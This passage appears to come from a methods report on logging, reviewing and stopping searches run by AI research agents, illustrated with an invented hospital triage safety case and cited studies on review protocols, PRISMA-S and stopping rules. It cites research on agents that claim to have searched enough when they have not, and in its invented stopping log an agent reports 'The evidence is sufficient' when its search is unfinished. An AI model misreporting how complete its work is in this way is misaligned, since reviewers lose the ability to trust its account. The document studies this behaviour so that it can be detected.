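Researchers can still lie about their trial runs, and checking for unreported ones is a separate task. No one has shown that the template improves research on agents. The supporting evidence comes from studies of people, where preregistered work tends to report smaller effects and more null results. This fits the idea that preregistration reduces selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

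### How often reviews depart from their protocols

A protocol constrains a search only if someone compares the two afterwards. Several groups have done this for published reviews:

- Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Inconsistencies in study eligibility criteria are common between non‐Cochrane systematic reviews*, checked the inclusion rules of 100 reviews registered on PROSPERO.
- Siebert (2023), in *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication*, compared 97 Cochrane reviews with 97 others, all published in 2018.
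- Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Reporting and Transparency in Published Protocols and Publications*, examined 35 umbrella reviews, which bring together existing systematic reviews.
- Santos, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, examined 129 registered reviews of light therapy.

In the table, core elements are the patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes and study types that a review covers.

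| Study | Reviews that departed from the protocol | Changes disclosed or explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 90% changed inclusion rules | One review of 90 explained a change |
| Siebert, Cochrane reviews | 55% changed core elements | 57% of changes |
| Siebert, other reviews | 67% changed core elements | 4% of changes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 89% changed inclusion rules | 35% of changes |
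| Santos and colleagues | 22% changed something, 5% in major ways | Not reported |

The rates vary widely partly because the researchers counted different things. Zhao and colleagues counted a difference even when one document just gave less detail than the other. In the light-therapy reviews, the most common departure was searching extra databases, which usually does no harm. A high rate of change therefore doesn't prove bias. Siebert describes an earlier study by Tricco and colleagues that found no statistically significant link between changed outcomes and favourable conclusions, though its groups may have been too small to show one.

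The failure to report changes is more worrying, because readers can't judge a change they don't know about. Cochrane reviews in Siebert's sample changed their core elements nearly as often as the other reviews, but they left 10 of 35 major changes unreported, compared with 44 of 46 in the others. Cochrane has required authors to report changes since 2008, and its editors have screened new reviews for this since 2013. This enforcement may explain the difference in reporting, but the comparison can't prove it because Cochrane teams may differ in other ways.

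Registration can also come too late to constrain the review. Santos and colleagues found that only 68% of the registered light-therapy reviews had registered before starting work. The review *Chinese herbal medicine combined with conventional therapy for gastric precancerous lesions* finished its original search on 31 March 2026 and registered on 9 July, after screening had begun. Its authors disclose this and do not present their later changes as planned.

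A registration number alone proves even less. *Methodological Rigor and Integrity of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses From Nursing‐Affiliated Institutions* examined 19 reviews that claimed PROSPERO registration. The researchers could find no registration for one, and another had used the details of a different team's project. *Addressing Care Gaps in Chronic Disease Management*, a 2026 review, had a PROSPERO entry that allowed only randomised studies and an internal protocol that allowed other designs. The review team followed the internal protocol and disclosed the conflict, but a less open team could choose between its two protocols after seeing the results. The triage company should have one protocol, and the hospital should have a copy before the search begins.

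### Changing the rules during a search

One objection to fixing the question and rules in advance is that good searches adapt. A research agent is useful largely because it learns from what it reads, and a rigid plan could force it to keep using poor search terms. The court recognised the same difficulty in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the 2012 decision that first approved machine learning for document review. It thought it unlikely that judges could approve a stopping point in advance, because the parties first had to train the software and check its results to see where relevant documents became scarce.

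The protocol can specify some adaptations in advance, so that the search can adapt without anyone changing a rule. Vaccaro allows staged designs, in which researchers write down beforehand what they will do if a given result appears. The triage protocol could require the agent to extend its coverage back to 2013 if the first 20 queries find fewer than ten eligible documents. It could also let the agent add synonyms freely, provided it logs them.

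Other changes need an amendment. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* accepts that authors may extend the search period or broaden inclusion rules that proved too narrow. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviews of the causes of disease, allows authors to adapt a protocol to the number and type of studies available, but warns them not to change it because of the studies' results. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* asks authors to report details of every amendment.

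Timing is the easiest thing for a reviewer to check. *Vitamin D Supplementation, Total Testosterone, and Androgen Bioavailability Markers in Adult Men* was supposed to include a search of Embase, a large medical database, but the research team's institution had no access. The team documented the change before screening any titles and acknowledged that the search might miss studies as a result. It could not have made the change to remove an unwelcome study, because it had not yet begun selecting studies.

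Vaguer assurances about when a rule changed deserve less weight. The protocol for *Airway management and anaesthetic interventions for children with cleft lip and/or palate* narrowed its inclusion rules to randomised trials after registration. It states that the team made this change before combining any results and that the change did not depend on the combined effects. But a team can know what individual trials found before it combines them, so a reviewer would also want to know which trials the team had read by then. An agent can open dozens of documents in minutes, so a date alone is not precise enough. The amendment should give the step in the search at which the rule changed, so that the reviewer can list everything the agent had already opened.

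Two invented amendments to the triage protocol illustrate this. At query 12, the agent finds that some hospitals file missed cases under "failure to escalate", so it adds the phrase to its searches. The documents show the reason for this change, which widens the search without removing anything. Later, just after the agent opens the unfavourable 80-patient audit, the company adds a minimum sample size of 100. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* warns of this kind of change, in which authors amend the inclusion rules to exclude a study that doesn't match their expectations.

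The company might answer that small studies are unreliable, which is often true. The reviewer can test that explanation by applying the new minimum to every document, including those the agent has already accepted. If the report still relies on a favourable study of 60 patients, the company has not applied its rule consistently. If it has, the reviewer can calculate the rule's effect. Suppose 12 of the 60 relevant documents cover fewer than 100 patients, and two of those favour the tool while ten count against it. The new rule leaves 34 documents for the claim and 14 against, which raises the average from +0.2 to (34 − 14)/48, or about +0.42.

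That shift doesn't prove bad faith, since a legitimate rule can also remove mostly unfavourable evidence. The agent might discover that a dozen damaging reports concern a different product with the same name, and it would be right to drop them. The reviewer could confirm this by opening the reports. The sample-size rule has no such support, because the company could have set a minimum before the search and chose not to. The safety case should therefore report its main result under the original rule, with the result under the amended rule beside it. To prevent such disputes, the protocol could let the agent widen the search on its own but require the hospital's agreement before anyone narrows the inclusion rules.

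## Recording queries and sources so that a search can be checked

To check whether the agent kept to the triage protocol, the hospital needs to see every query the agent ran, where the agent ran it and what came back. A statement such as "we searched PubMed and the web for studies of AI triage" is not enough, because it would be true even if the search were lopsided.

In *PRISMA-S*, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) list 16 items that a review team should report about its literature search. They started with 405 candidate items from 61 sources and narrowed them down through expert surveys, a conference and public comment. The standard covers only reporting, so a team can follow it perfectly and still search badly.

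### The 16 items, translated for an agent

| PRISMA-S item | What a research agent should record |
|---|---|
| **Where it searched** | |
| 1. Database name | The database and the service that gave access to it |
| 2. Multi-database searching | Every database behind a combined search |
| 3. Study registries | Each trial register, including any where it found nothing |
| 4. Online resources and browsing | Each website, the search box it used there, and any cap on the results it looked at |
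| 5. Citation searching | The starting paper, and whether the agent followed the papers it cites or the papers that cite it |
| 6. Contacts | Requests to researchers, hospitals or manufacturers for unpublished data, and the replies |
| 7. Other methods | "Similar articles" links, files from the user, notes from an earlier session |
| **What it searched for** | |
| 8. Full search strategies | The exact text of every query, copied from the call to the search tool |
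| 9. Limits and restrictions | Date, language and document-type settings, with reasons, or a statement that there were none |
| 10. Search filters | Any ready-made block of search terms, such as one for finding randomised trials, and any changes to it |
| 11. Prior work | Queries it reused from an earlier review or session |
| **When it searched** | |
| 12. Updates | Later reruns, and any change of wording or source |
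| 13. Dates of searches | Date, time and time zone of each query |
| **Who checked the search** | |
| 14. Peer review | Who reviewed the queries, when, and what changed as a result |
| **What came back** | |
| 15. Total records | The number of results for each query and each source |
| 16. Deduplication | How the software recognised duplicates, and which ones it removed |

Seemingly trivial details of a search can change its results. At least ten services offer MEDLINE, a large database of medical papers, and they search it in different ways, so a reviewer who wants to repeat a search needs to know which service the agent used. Indexers may take six months or more to label a paper as a randomised trial, so an agent that limits its search to papers with that label will miss some of the newest trials. Deduplication software that matches documents by title alone could treat a hospital's 2023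 and 2024 audits as duplicates and drop the less favourable one.

### How repeatable published searches are

Human review teams often leave these details out. In *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023) tried to rerun the 453 database searches in a random sample of 100 reviews. Only 22 searches (4.9%) were reported with all six PRISMA-S items that apply to any database search. The researchers came within 10% of the original number of results for 47 searches (10.4%) and were off by more than 1,000% for six. They could fully reproduce only one of the 100 reviews.

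Most of these failures came from poor reporting. The researchers could compare the old and new counts for only 88 searches, and the counts differed by no more than 10% in 47 of them. Reviews gave the exact date for just 23% of searches, and named both the database and the service for 47%. Nearly all the reviews were published in 2021, the same year as PRISMA-S, so few of the teams could have followed it.

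Estimates of how many reviews report a reproducible search also depend on how strict the test is. Koffel and Rethlefsen (2016), in *Reproducibility of Search Strategies Is Poor in Systematic Reviews*, judged that 13% of 272 reviews gave a reproducible strategy for every database. *The case of the disappearing librarians* used a looser test and reported a reproducible search in 78% of 209 reviews.

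Passing even a strict reproducibility test is weak evidence that a search is good. Ten of the 16 searches that passed every check in the 2023 study contained errors, such as missing parentheses. The study also compared only the number of results, so two searches could count as matching even if they found different papers.

An agent should find complete reporting easier than a human team does, because its software can copy the query, time and result count automatically.

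### One complete query entry

Once the triage agent has picked up the phrase "failure to escalate" at query 12, its next entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Query number | 13 of 40, run 1 |
| Source | National incident database, through its own search service |
| Text the agent sent | ("failure to escalate" OR "delayed recognition") AND triage AND (software OR algorithm) |
| Text the service ran | Identical, according to the service's response |
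| Limits | Incidents from 1 January 2018 to 5 March 2026, as in the protocol. No language limit |
| Filters and reused queries | None |
| Date and time | 5 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Results | 64 matches, all returned, in order of relevance |
| Duplicates | 23 from earlier queries, matched by incident number. 41 new |
| Purpose | Contrary evidence |
| Reason for the query | Document 44, a hospital audit the agent opened after query 12, uses "failure to escalate" |
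| Agent | Version 3.2, model version of 10 February 2026, settings attached |
| Saved response | File q13, with every title and snippet in its original order |
| Peer review | The hospital's librarian checked the query on 6 March and asked for no changes |
| Updates | None |

The rest of the record can refer to this entry by its query number. Jaradeh and Auer argue that an agent should link each statement in its report to the exact query behind it and to a stable identifier for the source, such as a PubMed number.

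### Queries that react to earlier results

Unlike human teams, which usually write their search in advance, agents write much of it as they go. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents had sent to a research search service. On average, 54% of the new terms in a query had already appeared in documents from earlier searches. Because 89% of the gaps between queries lasted under a minute, the record needs times to the second.

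*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the words in each query by where they first appeared: the user's request, an earlier query, a retrieved document or none of these. In the triage search, this would trace "failure to escalate" to document 44. Such a match doesn't prove that the agent learned the words from the document, because it may have known them already. If "clinically safe" recurs in the queries and traces back to the company's prompt, the company's framing has shaped the search.

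The search service's log can't supply all of this. The log that Ning and colleagues studied recorded the query text, the time, the collection and the number of documents requested, but not the agent's model, instructions or memory. The triage company therefore has to keep its own log on the agent's side.

### Queries that the company never sees

That is harder when the model's provider also runs the search tool. According to AWS's *Web Search* documentation, the model decides whether to search, sends one or more queries, and can reword them if the first results aren't enough. AWS runs a separate search system in each region, so the record should include the region. By contrast, Microsoft's *Web search* documentation says that in the simplest mode, the model passes the user's query straight to the search tool.

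The returned search log may be incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, the record of a search "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. In late 2025, users complained in thread titles on OpenAI's developer forum that the log showed a wrong query after multiple searches and listed sources with no query. These complaints are unconfirmed, and OpenAI may have fixed any faults since.

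The safer design is for the company to run the search tool itself, so that its software handles every query and response. If it has to use a hosted tool, the entry should state that the query text is missing. The company shouldn't let the model reconstruct the query from memory, because nobody could check whether the reconstruction was accurate.

### Whether a model searches the same way twice

Rerunning the agent won't recover a missing query, because models often word their queries differently each time. *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024) tested this by prompting models to write database queries, using fixed random seeds, which are numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable. Results still varied widely. With one prompt, average precision was 0.345 for one version of GPT-3.5 and 0.064 for the next. Those models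 are long out of date, but the gap shows why the protocol names an exact version. The models tested also misplaced parentheses in 1,771 of 11,200 queries, which can change what a database returns. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) notes that an earlier study did not document its seed or temperature (a setting for how random the output is).

Fixed settings may not be enough to make a search repeatable either. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) reports a test in which a model rewrote the same 100 queries three times, with settings meant to remove all randomness. Recall within the first 1,000 results was 71%, 70% and 75%. The researchers considered this reproducible, which is fair for comparing search methods. In a safety case, though, the most damaging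 study could be among the documents that one run finds and another misses.

Small differences add up over a whole investigation. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times on one day in April 2026. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of shared sources divided by the total number of distinct sources across the two. The median was just over 0.01, so two typical reports, each citing 79 web addresses, would have had about two in common. The reports overlapped more in the organisations, products and other names they mentioned, with a median of 0.12.

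That is one agent and one prompt, and the experiment can't separate differences in searching from differences in what the agent chose to cite. Other systems are steadier:

- *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports overlaps of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity, counting whole websites instead of individual pages.
- In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, 41.8% of repeated pairs in large communities had identical sources. The rest had a median overlap of 0.26.
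- In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent wrote the same research plan 30 times. Its reading varied, but the three papers it opened most often appeared in 73% to 90% of the plans, depending on the model and the experiment.
- For *Comparing how Large Language Models perform against keyword-based searches* (2026), researchers typed "retail" five times into an AI-based search tool for datasets and got the same results each time. No agent was writing the queries.

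If the hospital reruns the triage agent and gets a different set of sources, then, it hasn't shown that the company's record is false.

### Repeating, replaying and inspecting a search

A reviewer can check a search in three ways, which need different material:

| Check | What the reviewer does | What it requires | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Sends the queries to the live source again, or reruns the whole agent | Exact queries, limits, dates and access to the source. For the agent, also the model version, prompts and settings | Whether a search today finds similar evidence |
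| Replay | Runs the queries on a frozen copy of the collection, or gives the agent the stored results | The frozen collection and its search software, or every stored response | What the agent saw at the time, and how it reacts to the same results |
| Inspect | Reads the queries, counts and saved pages | A complete log, but no working search tool | Slanted wording, errors and departures from the protocol |

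Repeating a search works best in databases that let the reviewer limit results by date of entry. The hospital could limit a PubMed search to the papers it held on 5 March, although PubMed may have edited some of their entries since. Searches of the live web usually can't be repeated exactly. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study that put 11,200 queries to ten models with live search, warns that the same script would return different sources today because the search indexes have changed. If a repeated search gives different results, the reviewer can't tell whether the index changed or the company altered its log.

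Replaying removes that uncertainty, provided the stored material is genuine. Ning and colleagues could replay their logged queries because the search service used fixed copies of the web. Some collections also time-stamp their contents. According to *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), this lets a searcher rerun an old query and get the same ranked list. Stored responses are more limited because they cover only the queries the agent has already made, so if the agent words a query differently during the replay, it gets no response.

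Inspecting the log is the easiest check, and it may be enough for most of the 40 triage queries. But inspection can't show whether the log is accurate, so the hospital should also choose a few database queries and repeat them.

### Saved pages and fixed collections

For the triage search, the company should save the full text of the 150 documents the agent opened and the complete response to each of the 40 queries. A manufacturer can edit a web page after a safety case cites it, and a link would then lead the reviewer to different evidence. Copyright may prevent the company from publishing everything it saves. PRISMA-S advises teams to remove abstracts, which are under copyright, before sharing their files publicly. The company could give the hospital the full copies and publish only the queries and identifiers. It should put the public part in a permanent archive, because supplements on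 journal websites can disappear. None of the 100 reviews in the 2023 study had used such an archive for its search strategy.

Saved pages show only what the agent found. Researchers use fixed document collections to test what else it could have found. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free search service over two copies of the web, one with about 87 million English pages from 2022 and one with over 180 million documents from late 2024. The same query returns the same ranking each time, and a second function retrieves the archived text of a page even if the live version has changed or disappeared.

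*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller collection built around 830 hard questions. An AI model proposed web pages to support each answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them and finding replacements. The researchers then added misleading or irrelevant pages from web searches, bringing the total to 100,195 documents.

Because the documents stayed the same, Chen and colleagues could change the search tool and nothing else. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer tool that matches by meaning. Its recall of the supporting documents rose from 61.7% to 79.0%. A record that gives the queries but not the search tool therefore omits something that can greatly affect the results. Fixed collections can also be very large. *CORE* (2026) tested agents on questions from BrowseComp-Plus with a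 collection of 553 million web documents.

Searching a fixed collection is less realistic than searching the live web. According to *CAFE* (2026), live search reflects real browsing but limits reproducible evaluation. A collection from 2024 contains nothing about a triage tool released in 2025. Both of DeepResearchGym's collections are in English, and the 2022 one favours frequently visited pages, so it probably holds few hospital incident reports. Chen and colleagues also dropped 137 questions because they couldn't download every page they needed, which leaves out some of the material that is hardest to reach on the real web. Fixed collections are therefore better for testing an agent before anyone relies on it, while the safety case itself needs a live search with saved copies of the pages.

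### Peer review of the queries

Librarians review each other's searches with a checklist called PRESS, which Cochrane's *PRISMA-S checklist* reprints. It covers how well the search matches the question and how it combines terms, as well as its subject headings, free-text words, spelling, syntax and limits. Two of its questions are especially useful for finding slant. One is whether the search includes synonyms and antonyms, so a reviewer checking a query about "accuracy" should also look for "error" and "missed". The other is whether the word NOT removes anything by accident. A search for "triage NOT children" would drop a study that found missed cases among both adults and children.

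Reviewers normally check queries before the search runs, but an agent writes most of its queries during the search. The hospital's librarian could check the opening queries and the planned queries for contrary evidence in advance, then check the rest in batches of ten while the agent can still correct its search.

### How a query list reveals slant

Suppose that 24 of the triage agent's 40 queries are for supporting evidence, such as "AI triage reduces missed cases", 11 are neutral and five are for evidence of failures. The protocol required at least 15 queries for contrary evidence, so the hospital can see the breach from the queries alone. It should also check where the agent sent those five queries. If they all went to PubMed and none to the incident database, the search for failures was even weaker.

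Sorting queries this way takes judgement. The query "AI triage accuracy" favours developers' evaluations, although it sounds neutral. Two people should label the queries separately, without seeing the results, then compare their labels. A model could help with long lists. Ning and colleagues used a model to label whether each query narrowed, broadened, shifted or repeated the previous one, and a second model's labels matched on 95% of 2,000 pairs. But two models can make the same mistake, and it is harder to judge whether a query is slanted than whether it repeats another.

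A balanced set of queries can still return unbalanced results. Suppose instead that the agent ran 20 supportive queries and 20 contrary ones, and that each supportive query returned 100 results and each contrary one 20. The supportive queries would then supply 2,000 of the 2,400 results, or five-sixths. The sources can add further bias. PRISMA-S notes that literature databases lean towards English-language papers with positive results. Search engines also match words rather than conclusions, so a search for "AI triage missed cases" may return a press release announcing that no cases were missed.

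A search for "AI triage accuracy" can also turn up a study that found the accuracy poor. To find out which way the results leaned, the reviewer has to score a sample of the results from each group of queries, using the same −1 to +1 scale as for the final report. If the results were balanced and the report was not, the agent left out evidence after the search, perhaps because the unfavourable studies ranked low and it never opened them.

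## Recording rankings, unopened results and the decision to stop

The triage agent never opened 1,350 of the documents it found. To learn why, the hospital needs a record of what the search tool showed the agent and why the search ended.

### What the search tool showed the agent

For each query, the record should list every result with its position, its score, whether the model received it and whether the agent opened it. It should also name the ranking method and give any cut-off below which the software discards results. The invented log excerpt below covers query 13, which returned 64 reports from the national incident database. The database ranked them by keyword match, and the company's software passed only the first 20 to the model.

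| Position | Title | Score | New? | Model saw it? | Opened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage software offline for two hours | 18.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Failure to escalate chest pain | 17.9 | No, from query 12 | Yes | Yes, after query 12 |
| 3 | Update changes urgency categories | 17.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Nurse overrides software rating | 16.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Delayed recognition of sepsis | 12.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
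| 31 | Missed stroke after low-urgency rating | 7.3 | Yes | No | No |

The agent opened the first three new results, at positions 1, 3 and 4, as the protocol required. It should also have opened any other result that mentioned missed or delayed cases, but it was shown such a title at position 9 and did not open the result. The stroke report at position 31 also qualified, but the company's cut-off kept it from reaching the model.

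The scores also show how far apart the results are. Positions 2 and 3 are almost tied, so a small change to the database could swap them, while position 31 is far behind. Scores from different search engines are not comparable, which is one reason to name the ranking method.

Some agents filter search results before the model reads them. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, recent versions of the tool let Claude write and run code that removes irrelevant material from the results. Anthropic reports in *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* that this improved performance on two search benchmarks. But code that kept only passages containing "accuracy" would also discard most incident reports before the model could read them. The record should therefore include the filtering code and the results before and after filtering.

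Hosted search tools supply only part of this log. OpenAI's tool records when the model searches, opens a page or looks for text within one. It can also list every address the model consulted, often more than the report cites. Its documentation doesn't describe scores or positions for text results. In Anthropic's example, a result consists of an address, a title, the page's age and its encrypted content, so the company would have to save its own readable copy of the page.

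A company that runs its own search tool can base its log on an existing format. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page, part of an open standard for recording what software does, includes a field that lists each retrieved document's identifier and score. The company would still have to record the cut-off and which documents the agent opened.

### Who or what ended the search

An agent may stop searching because it judges that it has enough evidence, because its instructions include a limit, or because the surrounding software cuts it off. The finished report looks the same in each case.

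Agents' judgements of their search results are a poor guide to when they stop searching. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes failed by returning paragraphs from unrelated questions. The seven agents they tested called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most of them rarely stopped searching because of that judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them at that point. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

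Telling small models that they had eight actions made them answer more often, but 51% to 79% of their answers on a failing source came on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the limit, the answers moved to the sixteenth action and the success rate did not improve. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt worked partly or not at all, while software that forced the agent to answer after five useless results worked for every model. The figures may not carry over to a 40-query search, because the tests used short factual questions, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, and four of the models were fairly small. Even so, the triage company would be wise to enforce its stopping rule in software instead of relying on the prompt.

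Agents can also stop much too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online shops designed to steer them towards particular products. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hardest tasks, it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product when the best one was further down. Agents often said they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs, so such a statement is weak evidence of a thorough search. Whoever controls the ranking can exploit an agent that settles for the first acceptable results. If the triage company runs the search tool and ranks its own white papers first, the agent may stop before it reaches an independent study.

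Limits in the software settings are easy to overlook. OpenAI's guide to deep research describes a setting that caps the total number of tool calls, and Anthropic has one that caps searches per turn. OpenAI also limits by default how much search text its tool returns, and warns that long research runs might stop at that limit. The record should give the value of every such setting along with the reason for stopping. For the triage search, the final entry could read:

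| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Last query | 40 of 40 |
| Ended by | The company's software, at the 40-query limit |
| Agent's last statement about coverage | "The evidence is sufficient" |
| New eligible documents in the last ten queries | 4 |
| Contrary-evidence queries completed | 5 of at least 15 |
| Documents never opened | 1,350 |
| Other limits in force | 20 results per query passed to the model |
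| Status under the protocol | Unfinished |

The agent's statement contradicts the rest of the entry. Without the rest, a reviewer would have only the statement.

### Comparing stopping rules

People who screen documents for medical reviews and lawsuits have developed many stopping rules, and each one gives a reviewer something different to check.

| Rule | When the search stops | What a reviewer can check |
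|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | After a set number of queries, calls or hours | What the search was still finding when the budget ran out |
| Run of irrelevant results | After, say, 50 irrelevant documents in a row | Whether the run happened and the documents were irrelevant |
| Nothing new | When further queries return almost no new documents | The number of new documents per query |
| Estimated total | On finding as many relevant documents as a random sample predicted | The sample and its margin of error |
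| Statistical recall target | When a test shows, with stated confidence, that recall has reached a target | The target, the confidence level and the calculation |
| Settled answer | When the evidence so far is clearly above or below a threshold | The threshold, and the order in which the documents arrived |
| Value of another document | When reading one more would cost more than it is likely to be worth | The values placed on right and wrong decisions |

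A run of irrelevant results is the most intuitive signal to stop searching, but one of the least reliable. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 methods for deciding when to stop screening on 81 collections that people had already screened in full. Software ranked the documents and updated its ranking as it learned which ones were relevant. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant documents found, on average, 34% of the relevant ones. Relevant documents often come in clusters, so a long run of irrelevant ones can come before another cluster. In the triage search, ten unproductive queries about "accuracy" could come just before the first productive one about "failure to escalate".

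Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that a longer run doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can know beforehand what length would stop a given search at about the right place. They argue that a stopping rule should instead state a recall target and a confidence level. They accept that a project may have to stop when its money runs out, but say it should still estimate how much it has probably missed.

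A random sample can give a rough estimate of how many relevant studies a collection contains. *When to stop reviewing* describes a collection of 10,000 studies in which a random sample of 100 contains five relevant ones. This suggests a total of 500, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,130. A reviewer who stopped after finding 500 might have found all the relevant studies or fewer than half of them. In Repke and colleagues' tests, a stopping rule of this kind missed its recall target in about half of the runs.

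Only one method in those tests, CMH, never stopped before reaching its target. It tests the hypothesis that recall is still below the target and stops once the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. With a 90% target, CMH screened on average another 28% of the documents that remained when the search reached the target. If the triage agent reached 90% recall after opening 700 of its 1,500 documents, it would open about 220 more at that rate, which is a much smaller burden for an agent than for a human team. Müller-Hansen helped to devise CMH and also worked on the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

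No such test can account for documents that the search never returned. From CMH, the hospital could tell that the agent had probably found 90% of the relevant documents among the 1,500, but not whether the 40 queries had missed a whole body of incident reports. To judge that, the hospital has to look at the queries and at how quickly the number of new documents was falling. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes a controller that stops an agent only when the supply of new documents has stayed near zero over many rounds and several attempts to redirect the search have failed. If parts of the question remain uncovered, the controller favours another attempt over stopping. Even so, an agent can run out of new documents because it keeps searching with the same vocabulary.

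Other stopping rules are based on the decision the evidence will inform rather than on recall. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) considered whether a medical test's accuracy was above or below a threshold. Their better rule stops when the estimate is at least one margin of error away from the threshold. Across 135 questions, its conclusion matched that of the full evidence 97% of the time for one measure of accuracy, after finding 31% of the relevant studies, and 93% of the time for another, after finding 42%.

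Stopping once the answer looks settled is efficient when the order of the documents is unrelated to their conclusions. It is risky for a safety case. If the ranking puts the company's favourable studies first, the answer will look settled before the agent reaches an unfavourable one. A reviewer could test for this by applying the stopping rule again to the same documents in a different order.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, weigh the benefit of another document against its cost. Their rule is to continue as long as

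ρ × EVPI > c,

where ρ is the probability that the next document bears on the decision, EVPI is the expected value of perfect information (how much better the decision would be, on average, if the truth were known) and c is the cost of reading the document. If ρ is 1% and perfect information is worth £50,000, reading on is worthwhile at any cost below £500 per document. The answer depends heavily on how much harm someone assigns to wrongly approving the tool. The company has a motive to set that figure low, so the hospital should set it, or at least see it.

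The triage protocol combines a nothing-new rule with a budget. The hospital can easily check whether the agent followed it, but the threshold of ten unproductive queries is arbitrary and does not reliably indicate recall. The company should therefore add a statistical check on the collected documents, or the hospital can sample the unread set later.

Many published reviews do not even report their rule for stopping screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded records without human review, and 57 did not state when people stopped screening and left the rest to the software.

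### Estimating what the whole pool supports

A detailed log can also help correct for one-sided reading. Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), a method Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the average evidence score of an entire candidate pool from the few documents an agent read. The basic idea comes from survey research. If a survey reaches one group of people four times as often as it should, each answer from that group should count for a quarter as much.

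The method has five steps:

1. Fix the candidate pool of N documents and the rule for scoring each one from −1 to +1.
2. Before the search, use information such as titles to predict every document's score. Call document i's prediction mᵢ and the average of all the predictions m̄.
3. During the search, log two probabilities at each round t. One, pₜ, is the probability that the agent would select the document it did, given everything that had happened so far. The other, sₜ, is the probability that the search would last until that round.
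4. Score each document the agent opened, and use the gap between its score and its prediction to correct m̄.
5. Shrink the correction to make the estimate more stable.

The fourth step uses the formula

raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ),

where K is the maximum number of rounds, Yₜ is the score of the document opened at round t and mₜ is its predicted score. The sum covers the rounds that took place.

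For example, an agent searches a pool of ten documents for one round, and the average predicted score in the pool is 0.1. The agent opens a document with a predicted score of 0.2 and an actual score of 0.8, so the prediction was 0.6 too low. The agent had a 0.4 probability of choosing it. The first round always happens, so s₁ is 1. The correction is 0.6 / (10 × 0.4 × 1) = 0.15, and the raw estimate is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25.

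If the agent had chosen at random, each document would have had a probability of 0.1, and the full surprise of 0.6 would have counted. This document was four times as likely to be chosen, so only a quarter of its surprise counts. The stopping probability works the same way. If only half of all searches reach round two, a document opened in that round counts double, to represent the searches that ended earlier.

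Over many repeated searches, the mean of the raw estimate equals the pool's true average even if the predictions are poor, provided the logged probabilities are correct and every document and round has some chance of occurring. A single estimate can still be far off. If the document in the example had a selection probability of 0.02, the correction would be 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and the estimate would be 3.1, even though the scale ends at 1.

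This is why CESS shrinks the correction by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

CESS estimate = m̄ + λ × (raw estimate − m̄).

With λ = 0.5, the estimate of 0.25 becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175. Estimates outside the range from −1 to +1 also need clipping to that range, and the order of shrinking and clipping can affect the result. Shrinking 3.1 and then clipping gives 1, but clipping first and then shrinking gives 0.55. Xiao and colleagues shrink first in their main medical test and clip first in their test of a public agent. An auditor should choose the order and λ before seeing any scores, because either can change the answer.

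### How well the correction works

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from medical reviews. Two language models wrote the queries, and four documents were selected per search. They also tested it on the public agent Open Deep Research, using the first two documents it selected in each of 216 searches. In the table, error is the estimate's average distance from the pool's true average, and order effect is how much the estimate changes when supporting documents come first instead of opposing ones.

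| Estimate | Medical questions: error | Order effect | Public agent: error | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
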